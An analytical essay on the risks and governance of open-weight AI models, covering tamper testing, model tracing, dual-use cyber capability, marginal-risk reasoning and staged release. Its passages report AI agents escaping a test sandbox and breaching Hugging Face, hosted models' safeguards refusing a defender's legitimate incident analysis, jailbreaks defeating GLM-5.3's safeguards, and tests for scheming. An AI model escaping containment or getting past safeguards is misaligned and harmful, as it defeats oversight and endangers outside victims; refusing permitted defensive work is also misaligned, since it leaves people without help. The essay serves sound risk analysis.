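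Leading developers publish little about how their models behave after tampering. Casper and colleagues read the reports on ten of the most downloaded models released in 2025. Six of the reports mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tampering tests. None mentioned ways of tracing the model after release. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have done work they did not report.

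Shared benchmarks need upkeep too, because developers can train models on public questions, which makes high scores less meaningful. Hugging Face used its own processors to test thousands of open models on the same questions for its Open LLM Leaderboard, but retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Users can still run the tests themselves, but they have to pay for the computing and make sure their settings match everyone else's.

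The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm caused by AI systems, largely from news reports. These reports seldom identify the exact model, and someone who misuses a private copy has no reason to report it. OpenSSL's experience suggests that a short list of incidents may only mean that few people are looking for them.

### Tracing which model came from which

If a model turns out to have a fault, its users need to know which derivatives might share it. A signed fingerprint cannot identify these derivatives, because it changes when anyone alters a single weight. Casper and colleagues describe other methods that are meant to work even after a model has been modified.

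A developer can plant a watermark, such as an odd response to a particular prompt or a faint pattern of noise spread across the weights, and later check whether a suspect model has it. Common changes such as fine-tuning, quantization, merging and pruning (removing less important weights) can make a watermark undetectable. Some watermarks are more durable, but even these can disappear if someone trains a new model on the watermarked model's answers.

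Heritage inference works without a planted mark because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay numerically close to its parent's. The weights of two models trained separately from random starting points are not close in this way. Researchers can therefore use statistical tests to judge whether two models are related, and they have reconstructed family trees from weights alone. The methods work best when each model has one parent. They still have trouble with merged models and with models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

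Comparing two models takes little computation, but a hub would have to make many comparisons. If it received 2,000 uploads a day and checked each against 500 well-known models, it would make a million comparisons a day. If one comparison in 1,000 gave a false match, staff would have 1,000 false matches to sort out each day. A hub could make fewer comparisons by first ruling out parents with a different internal structure, and by asking uploaders to name the parent and testing only that claim.

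A third method would let a developer prove how it trained a model, for example that it excluded certain data, without publishing the training data. The cryptography currently requires far too much computation for large models. It is also better suited to proving simple facts about training than broad claims about safety.

### What volunteers can supply

Several of these jobs suit peer production. A volunteer can add a missing parent model to a model card in minutes, or repeat someone else's test. A second person can often check the result with little effort. Volunteers could probably document most popular models and test them for ordinary faults if hubs gave them a shared place to record the results. On Hugging Face, they can already propose changes to a model's card, but the uploader decides whether to accept them.

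Tests for dangerous capabilities are much harder to divide among contributors. Only a specialist can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Readers could also learn what to ask from published test questions, and which model to download from published results. A public page that anyone can edit is therefore a poor place for this work, even though outsiders have good reason to want the tests checked.

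A single tampering test is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But attackers can vary the training data, the method and many settings, and a safeguard that resists one combination may fail against another. At $30 each, 100 attempts on each of 1,000 derivatives would cost $3 million, more than the Core Infrastructure Initiative had for all its projects in a year. Testing original models thoroughly and only a sample of derivatives would cost far less but could miss some dangerous derivatives.

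Independent testers also face legal risk. Some major developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and some have terms that obstruct their work. A university or government institute can get legal advice and arrange secure access to sensitive tests, which a volunteer working alone usually cannot. OpenSSL's recovery suggests that it is workable for a few paid specialists to do the hardest work and review what many occasional contributors send in.

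### Who is paying

Casper and colleagues note that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. Part of the reason is that everyone benefits from shared testing whether or not they pay for it, as with OpenSSL before 2014. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the donors of $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, partly to help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated reports. The grants total more than twice what the Core Infrastructure Initiative raised, but they are meant for ordinary software, not the upkeep of models.

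Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, now a Linux Foundation project, on 27 July 2026. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* sets out a plan to fix and disclose software flaws using open technologies. In the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, members promise to test systems together, share evidence and turn discoveries into protections anyone can use. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

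Members have contributed useful tools. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes Nvidia's contribution, NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists others, including Hugging Face's safetensors format and Microsoft's MDASH, which directs AI agents to find and debate exploitable bugs. These tools can save skilled people time, but a scanner that finds more bugs also gives maintainers more reports to check, unless the people running it check its findings first.

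The alliance also wants regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia sells the processors that run these models, so it gains when more people use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not in the alliance at its launch (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026), although OpenAI and Google had signed a separate industry letter supporting open weights.

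None of this makes the tools less useful, and the companies that backed OpenSSL's recovery also had commercial reasons. But a member that profits from wider use of open models is badly placed to judge whether a model is too dangerous. If the alliance pays for tests of a model's dangers, the testers should be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion, even if they must keep the details secret.

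## Dual-use capability and harm to outsiders

Companies started paying for OpenSSL's upkeep after the Heartbleed bug exposed their own servers and customers. Many repairs to a commons begin this way, because the people harmed by a failure are largely the people who use the resource. Misuse of a model, however, can harm people who don't use it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the model has worked well for its user, and the patients whose operations are cancelled may never have heard of it.

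Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. A maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it need much the same skill to find it.

### Who bears the harm

Wikipedia's editors can see vandalism because it appears on pages they read, but misuse of a model happens on a private machine. Any evidence usually ends up in the victim's logs, which may not show which model the attacker used. The people who maintain and use the model may never learn of the harm, and if they do, they have less to gain from preventing it than its victims.

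Suppose 100,000 people each get $100 of value a year from a model, and a few criminals use it to do $50 million of damage to outsiders. The users gain $10 million in total, so society would be better off without the model, but users voting purely in their own interest would keep it. If the same damage fell on the users, it would cost each of them $500, and they would vote to withdraw the model or pay for safeguards.

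Outsiders can also benefit. When someone uses a model to find a flaw in the Linux kernel and reports it, the fix can protect many devices whose owners never downloaded the model. The users' vote leaves out both this benefit and the damage. Whether outsiders gain or lose overall is a question of fact, and the answer may differ by capability.

### Encryption and hacking tools

Free software has raised the dual-use problem before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that lets ordinary people encrypt their email. US export law treated strong encryption as a munition, and the government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps, and some did. But online banking and shopping came to depend on strong encryption, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the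 export rules.

Open encryption software is easy to justify because it mainly protects people. A burglar can use it to hide messages about a burglary but still has to commit the burglary, and the same software protects the victim's bank account.

Security-testing tools are a closer comparison. Metasploit, which the researcher HD Moore released in 2003, collects working attacks on known software flaws. Administrators use it to check whether their servers are protected, and attackers use it to break into servers that aren't. Most of the flaws it exploits already have a fix, so potential victims can usually protect themselves.

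Mimikatz did more visible harm. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, wrote it in 2011 to show that Windows kept passwords in memory in a form an intruder could recover. Microsoft did not at first treat this as a serious flaw, but later changed Windows to make the passwords harder to steal. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya used the Mimikatz technique, along with leaked American hacking tools, to spread through company networks. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and most of the victims had no connection to Mimikatz.

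The security profession still largely accepts publishing attack tools such as Metasploit, reasoning that attackers would build them anyway and that defenders need to see what they face. That reasoning deserves weight, but it developed around programs that automate particular steps. Someone using Metasploit has to choose a target, notice when an attack fails and think of another. An AI agent can do some of that work, so its operator needs less skill.

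### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research does more to enable misuse or to protect against it. They considered whether attackers could understand and apply the knowledge, and whether attackers would have obtained it anyway. They also considered how much effort would go into finding a defense, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread to everyone who needs it.

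These criteria favour disclosing software flaws, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, the vendor can usually write a patch, and the patch costs almost nothing to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing such flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but warned AI researchers against assuming the same of their own work. For example, a program that imitates a relative's voice exploits a person's trust, which nobody can patch.

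Shevlane and Dafoe's warning still largely holds, though later models have complicated it in both directions. AI systems became good at finding software flaws, which brought much of the AI debate back to software security, the field where disclosure has worked best. But Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about published knowledge, which an attacker has to learn before using. A capable model can apply that knowledge for the attacker, so attackers' lack of skill protects outsiders less than it did in 2020.

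### Measuring marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more practical test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst identifies a specific threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of the added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Under this test, showing that a chatbot can describe a dangerous virus is weak evidence of added risk if a search engine gives the same description.

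Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence too thin to establish the marginal risk. In their worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because tools already existed and defenders could use the same technology. They found better evidence of added harm from nonconsensual sexual images of real people, which image generators had made much easier to produce. The thousands of models for making such images that users later moved from Civitai to Hugging Face are consistent with that finding.

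Their judgement about software flaws was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it needs revisiting. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) still made a version of the argument in June 2026, pointing out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find. That is a good reason to doubt that such models give experts entirely new powers. It is less relevant to attackers with little expertise, who may not be able to find the bugs without a model.

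The comparison can also miss accumulated risk when developers apply it to one release at a time. If each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the last one, yet the chance has risen by 15 points. Developers could detect the total increase by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

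### A test of the worst case

OpenAI used a marginal-risk comparison when it decided whether to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattack. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattack, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

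The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Testing a modified model was the right approach, since attackers can modify it too. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it could test only the methods and tools it had in 2025. People who downloaded the weights can combine them with better training data and agent software for years. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss added little risk when it was released, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with it later.

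### How far open models trail closed ones

For software attacks, the gap between open and closed models shows roughly how long defenders have before an ability that only closed models offer becomes available for download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and compares their release dates:

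gap = release date of the open model − release date of the comparable closed model

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. It rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

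AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattack even when it came out.

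These results give the overall estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The short tasks are stronger evidence than the ranges because there are far more of them. On the ranges, the institute could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the institute did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

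The open models were cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Short tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers had already worried that low prices make it easier to automate attacks and tailor them to individual victims.

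An open-weight model can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much closed models had improved since February. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how much control over the program the model can gain from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model announced in April, scored 57.2 percent.

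GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak, but it never refused during 10 exercises in building working attacks from known flaws. Dual-use requests are ordinarily hard to screen because a request to exploit a flaw in a test program looks the same whether the person plans to fix the flaw or use it in an attack.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, soon overtook GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3, an open model launched in July 2026. The British and American institutes tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones",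 it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Those averages are reassuring, but Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker can try more than once. If the true chance of success is one in ten and attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

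One success in ten attempts is too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Still, a model well behind the leaders can be dangerous to a small organisation with no one guarding its network. Independent tests have not yet established how much more the tested model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights.

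### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

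OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. That failure supports this view of open models in July, but it is little evidence about GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3 is an older model from another company.

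Anthropic published the most critical assessment on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview can. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities.

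Z.ai disagrees about the safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, the company added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks while allowing bug fixing and authorised testing. The disagreement comes partly from the difference between Z.ai's hosted service and the downloadable weights. Screening and monitoring can work on Z.ai's own servers, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. People who have a model's weights can also often remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Anthropic's figures therefore matter most for casual misusers, who use the model unmodified.

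Both companies have commercial interests in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Z.ai benefits when more people adopt its open ones. Independent tests are more useful than either company's account.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used its initial access to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)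 adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

Irregular also found that some high scores may partly reflect memorized code. In separate tests, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original code can detect what has changed, but this helps little in finding flaws that were always there. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorization may inflate scores for open and closed models alike without changing their ranking much.

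Government tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the news site 日本時事新聞.

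Anthropic's concern is therefore well founded, although the tests measure ability rather than actual attacks and do not show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at everything. Shortly before the launch, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers are adopting open tools, but agent software can run on closed models as well as open ones.

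### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-documented recent attack by AI agents came from a closed developer, and the victim used an open model to investigate it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the wider internet. Its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to closed networks. OpenAI confirms in its technical report on the incident that the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they set up a base through a connection that a customer of the hosting company Modal had left unsecured.

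The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and that this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on a server. The agents then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets.

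Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on its own systems during the analysis.

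This is a strong example of a defender benefiting from an open model, because the delay was real and the need was urgent. It also shows that keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that outsiders are safe from it. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not yet know which model had attacked it or whether that model was open or closed.

The case for open weights is weaker if closed developers can recognise defenders in advance. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Such programmes could spare other victims the same refusals. However, a small hospital may not think to apply until after an attack, and would still have to send its data to an outside company. The hospital might also lack the hardware and staff to run GLM-5.2 itself. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose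 and check a model they can run themselves before an incident, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Privacy and dispersed power

Open weights offer privacy to anyone with confidential records, such as the investigators who wanted to keep stolen credentials in-house. AISI warns about misuse but counts this privacy among the benefits of open weights, and it needs access to weights for some of its own safety research.

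Other supporters worry about who will control the technology. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The same article contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is more cautious. Both companies have obvious interests in the debate, but Seger's argument doesn't depend on them.

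Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, and a volunteer who maintains an obscure library was not entitled to access. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools.

If a few companies came to dominate AI, many of the people who lost out would also be outsiders with no vote in those companies' decisions, so concern for outsiders doesn't automatically favour closed models. But an open model limits the leading companies' power most when it is nearly as good as theirs, which is also when it helps attackers most. A gap of 4 to 7 months between open models and the leading companies' models would therefore reassure someone worried mainly about concentration but trouble someone worried mainly about attacks.

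### Cyber defence as a race

Defenders have already used AI to find many security flaws in software. Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai says its GLM models have found over 2,400, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used Apache and VMware software, and that more than 1,000 of the total are critical or high-severity. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

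Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users, however. An attacker who starts looking at the same time as the defenders gets in first if:

time to find the flaw + time to build an attack < time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it

Suppose that finding a flaw takes either side 60 days without AI. Building an attack takes another 60 days, while writing a fix takes 10 and installing it takes 30. The defenders finish on day 100, before the attackers are ready on day 120. Now suppose that both sides get a model that finds the flaw in one day and builds the attack in one more. The defenders finish on day 41, but the attackers are ready on day 2. Equal access helps the attackers more because the model speeds up all of their work but only the first step of the defenders' work.

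In this example, the defenders win if they get the model more than 39 days before the attackers, and a 4-month gap between closed and open models gives them about 120 days. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why AISI describes that gap as preparation time. AI can also help defenders write fixes faster, and automatic updates can speed up installation, so the head start they need may shrink.

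Defenders with early access have to use it on the right software, though, and maintainers have to keep up with the reports. If each of Z.ai's 2,400 reports took as long to check as a report to curl did, checking them all would take 3,600 person-hours before anyone wrote a fix. Some owners will also install the fix late or never, as happened with Log4j and Heartbleed, and no realistic head start for defenders will protect those owners' machines.

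Open models could still favour defence in the long run, since fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. The danger is in the transition, while old software is still full of flaws that nobody needed to fix when they were hard to find. Programmers also keep writing new flaws, but they can increasingly use AI to catch them before release, when attackers can't yet exploit them.

### Why biology is harder to defend

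By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, biology differs from software because finding a solution and spreading it both take much longer, and people die in the meantime. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccine won approval that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but manufacturers then had to make billions of doses and health workers had to inject them.

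Biological attackers also face more obstacles than cyberattackers. A model can write and test an attack program on the same computer, but growing a virus requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and do delicate laboratory work, much of which people learn by practice. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen for dangerous sequences, which provides a chance to stop an attack before it starts. A model that gives accurate instructions may therefore add less risk than its answers suggest, especially when the user has no laboratory.

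The evidence on current open models is also more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. It therefore shows weak safeguards, but not that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap applies only to cyber abilities, so biologists can't assume that they also have 4 to 7 months.

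Open weights probably offer defenders less in biology than in software. Thousands of small software projects need to look for flaws in their own code, and many will never qualify for a closed developer's trusted-access programme. Universities, companies and public agencies do most of the work of designing vaccines and tracking outbreaks, and a developer can identify them and give them supervised access. Some of them, particularly in poorer countries, might still lose out if the best models stayed closed. But a mistaken release could do far more harm in biology than in software, and defenders would be much less able to repair it. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the case for withholding its weights would be strong even if most of its users were honest.

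## Deciding what to release, and when

A developer cannot take back weights it has published, so it has to do most of its safety work before publication. Free-software projects also hold some things back for a while, although they are known for working in public.

### Secrecy with a deadline

Debian gives new software to its more adventurous users first. A developer uploads a package to the unstable branch. It moves to the testing branch, usually after two to ten days, if it passes automatic checks and nobody reports a serious new bug. About every two years the release team stops accepting most changes to testing, spends some months fixing the worst remaining faults, and publishes the result as the new stable version. These stages gave Freund time to notice his slow logins before the xz backdoor reached stable users, although it had already entered testing.

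Security flaws need more secrecy. Linux distributions discuss them before publication on a private mailing list, linux-distros, so that their fixes are ready at the same time. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits this period of secrecy, or embargo, to 14 days. It describes less than seven days as preferable and one day as a reasonable minimum.

An embargo on the linux-distros mailing list starts with the first message to the list, whereas the Linux kernel's own security team occasionally sets embargoes that start only when a fix is available, according to kernel documentation archived by Patchew. Anyone who reports a flaw to linux-distros must publish it within 14 days, even if nobody has finished a patch, according to instructions posted to the oss-sec mailing list. A slow vendor therefore cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Openwall suggests that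 people who need more time wait before telling linux-distros.

Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, conceded that the 14-day limit might be too short for some fixes, especially for flaws in processors. Google told chip makers about two such flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in June 2017, and the public did not learn of them until January 2018. Solar Designer also worried that people misunderstood the list as "permanently-private rather than temporarily-private".

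Distributions join the list by meeting published criteria, including a public record of fixing flaws promptly. The secrecy is therefore temporary, and the information is shared only with people who can use it to protect others. These are useful precedents for delaying a model, but an embargo on a flaw usually ends with a patch, whereas delaying a model makes it no less dangerous unless someone uses the time to change it, learn about it or prepare for it.

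### What a delay is worth

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness whose value was uncertain. They showed that waiting has an extra value when development cannot be undone, because the person deciding may learn something in the meantime and can still develop the land later.

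Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or test the model for two months first. If it publishes now, users gain benefits worth 10 during those two months and 90 afterwards. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 500. Testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous, and the developer would then publish it only if it was safe. The expected results are:

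publish now = 10 + 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 50

test first = 0.9 × 90 = 81

Testing first is better by 31, even though the model is probably safe. Now suppose that the model is closed, so the developer can withdraw it after two months, and that a dangerous model would do only 50 of its 500 harm by then. Launching immediately and withdrawing the model if it proves dangerous gives:

launch, then withdraw if dangerous = 10 + 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 50 = 86

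This is better than the 81 from testing first, so the delay that makes sense for open weights would be a small mistake for the closed model.

Real tests miss some dangers. If the test has no false alarms, the gain from delaying an open release is:

gain from waiting = p × d × (H − B) − b

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that the test detects the danger, H is the harm, B is the later benefit and b is the benefit lost during the delay. With the numbers above, the delay is worthwhile only if the test would detect at least 24 percent of dangerous models. If nobody learns anything during the delay, users lose 10, though defenders may still use the time to patch their systems, which would lower H. The delay is also a mistake if b is large. If b were 50 because security teams urgently needed the model, the delay would leave everyone worse off by 9 even with a perfect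 test.

Developers often argue that a rival will soon publish something similar anyway. This justifies hurrying only if the rival's model would replace this one more completely for criminals than for everyone else. Suppose that because of the rival, this release adds only 30 percent of the harm, or 150, but still adds all of the benefits. Waiting is then worse than publishing by 4, so the developer should publish. If the release also adds only 30 percent of the benefits, because honest users could use the rival's model too, every term shrinks by the same proportion and waiting is still better, by 9.3. The argument is usually more convincing as an account of the developer's private interests, since it can lose customers by being late.

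OpenAI's language model GPT-2 shows how rivals can shorten a delay. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, citing fears of misuse, and released larger ones in May and August. Two computer-science graduates published their own copy of the largest version in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so the delay probably prevented little harm, but it gave researchers several months to study the smaller versions.

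### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company, released two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company's own tests covered weapons and cyberattack, misuse more generally, and harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and with text, images and audio.

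Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to reveal dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme against its operators, sabotage work or recognise that it was being tested.

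Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyberattack tests. It found no new danger, and the modified models remained comparable to other open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

That conclusion is plausible for models that Thinking Machines places behind the leaders. But its fine-tuning test was less demanding than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. OpenAI trained its model to be better at biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines mainly trained away refusals. The Thinking Machines test shows what someone could do by removing the safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of what capabilities a skilled team could add.

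For more capable models, the company proposes widening access in stages. A few users would get the model through a monitored service, then the general public would, and the weights might be released later. Hosted fine-tuning, which comes between the service and the weights, lets customers train the model on their own data while the developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse or cut someone off. Vetted safety researchers could also study the model's internal workings. Each stage should begin only if the evidence from the previous one supports it, and some models' weights might never be released.

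Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop a release. Those are the hardest parts of the plan. Misuse on a monitored service is also an imperfect guide to misuse after release, because a careful criminal may wait for open weights, whose use nobody can monitor.

Some technical methods could add intermediate stages of release. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which some layers of a model run on the user's machine and others stay on the developer's server. Passing data between the two adds delays, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the layers kept on the server when the model is large. Another method lets people run a model on encrypted data, but it can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the 753 billion in GLM-5.3.

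### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, when they appeared on Hugging Face. In a statement quoted by traeai, the company called this "a staged approach to release" that would begin with selected security partners. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

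It is unclear who had access during those two weeks. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice, in which security partners got access first, Z.ai then opened the model more widely through its own service, and the weights came last. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still private, lists the model as available to subscribers and to developers who paid per use. If so, the partners had little or no head start over paying customers, although Z.ai could monitor what those customers did.

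The evaluation's findings are also unclear. The model card for *GLM-5.3* reports capability scores but no results from the security partners. The scores were a reason for caution. Given up to six hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of building working attacks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled, to 54.4 percent. Z.ai says these abilities developed faster than it expected.

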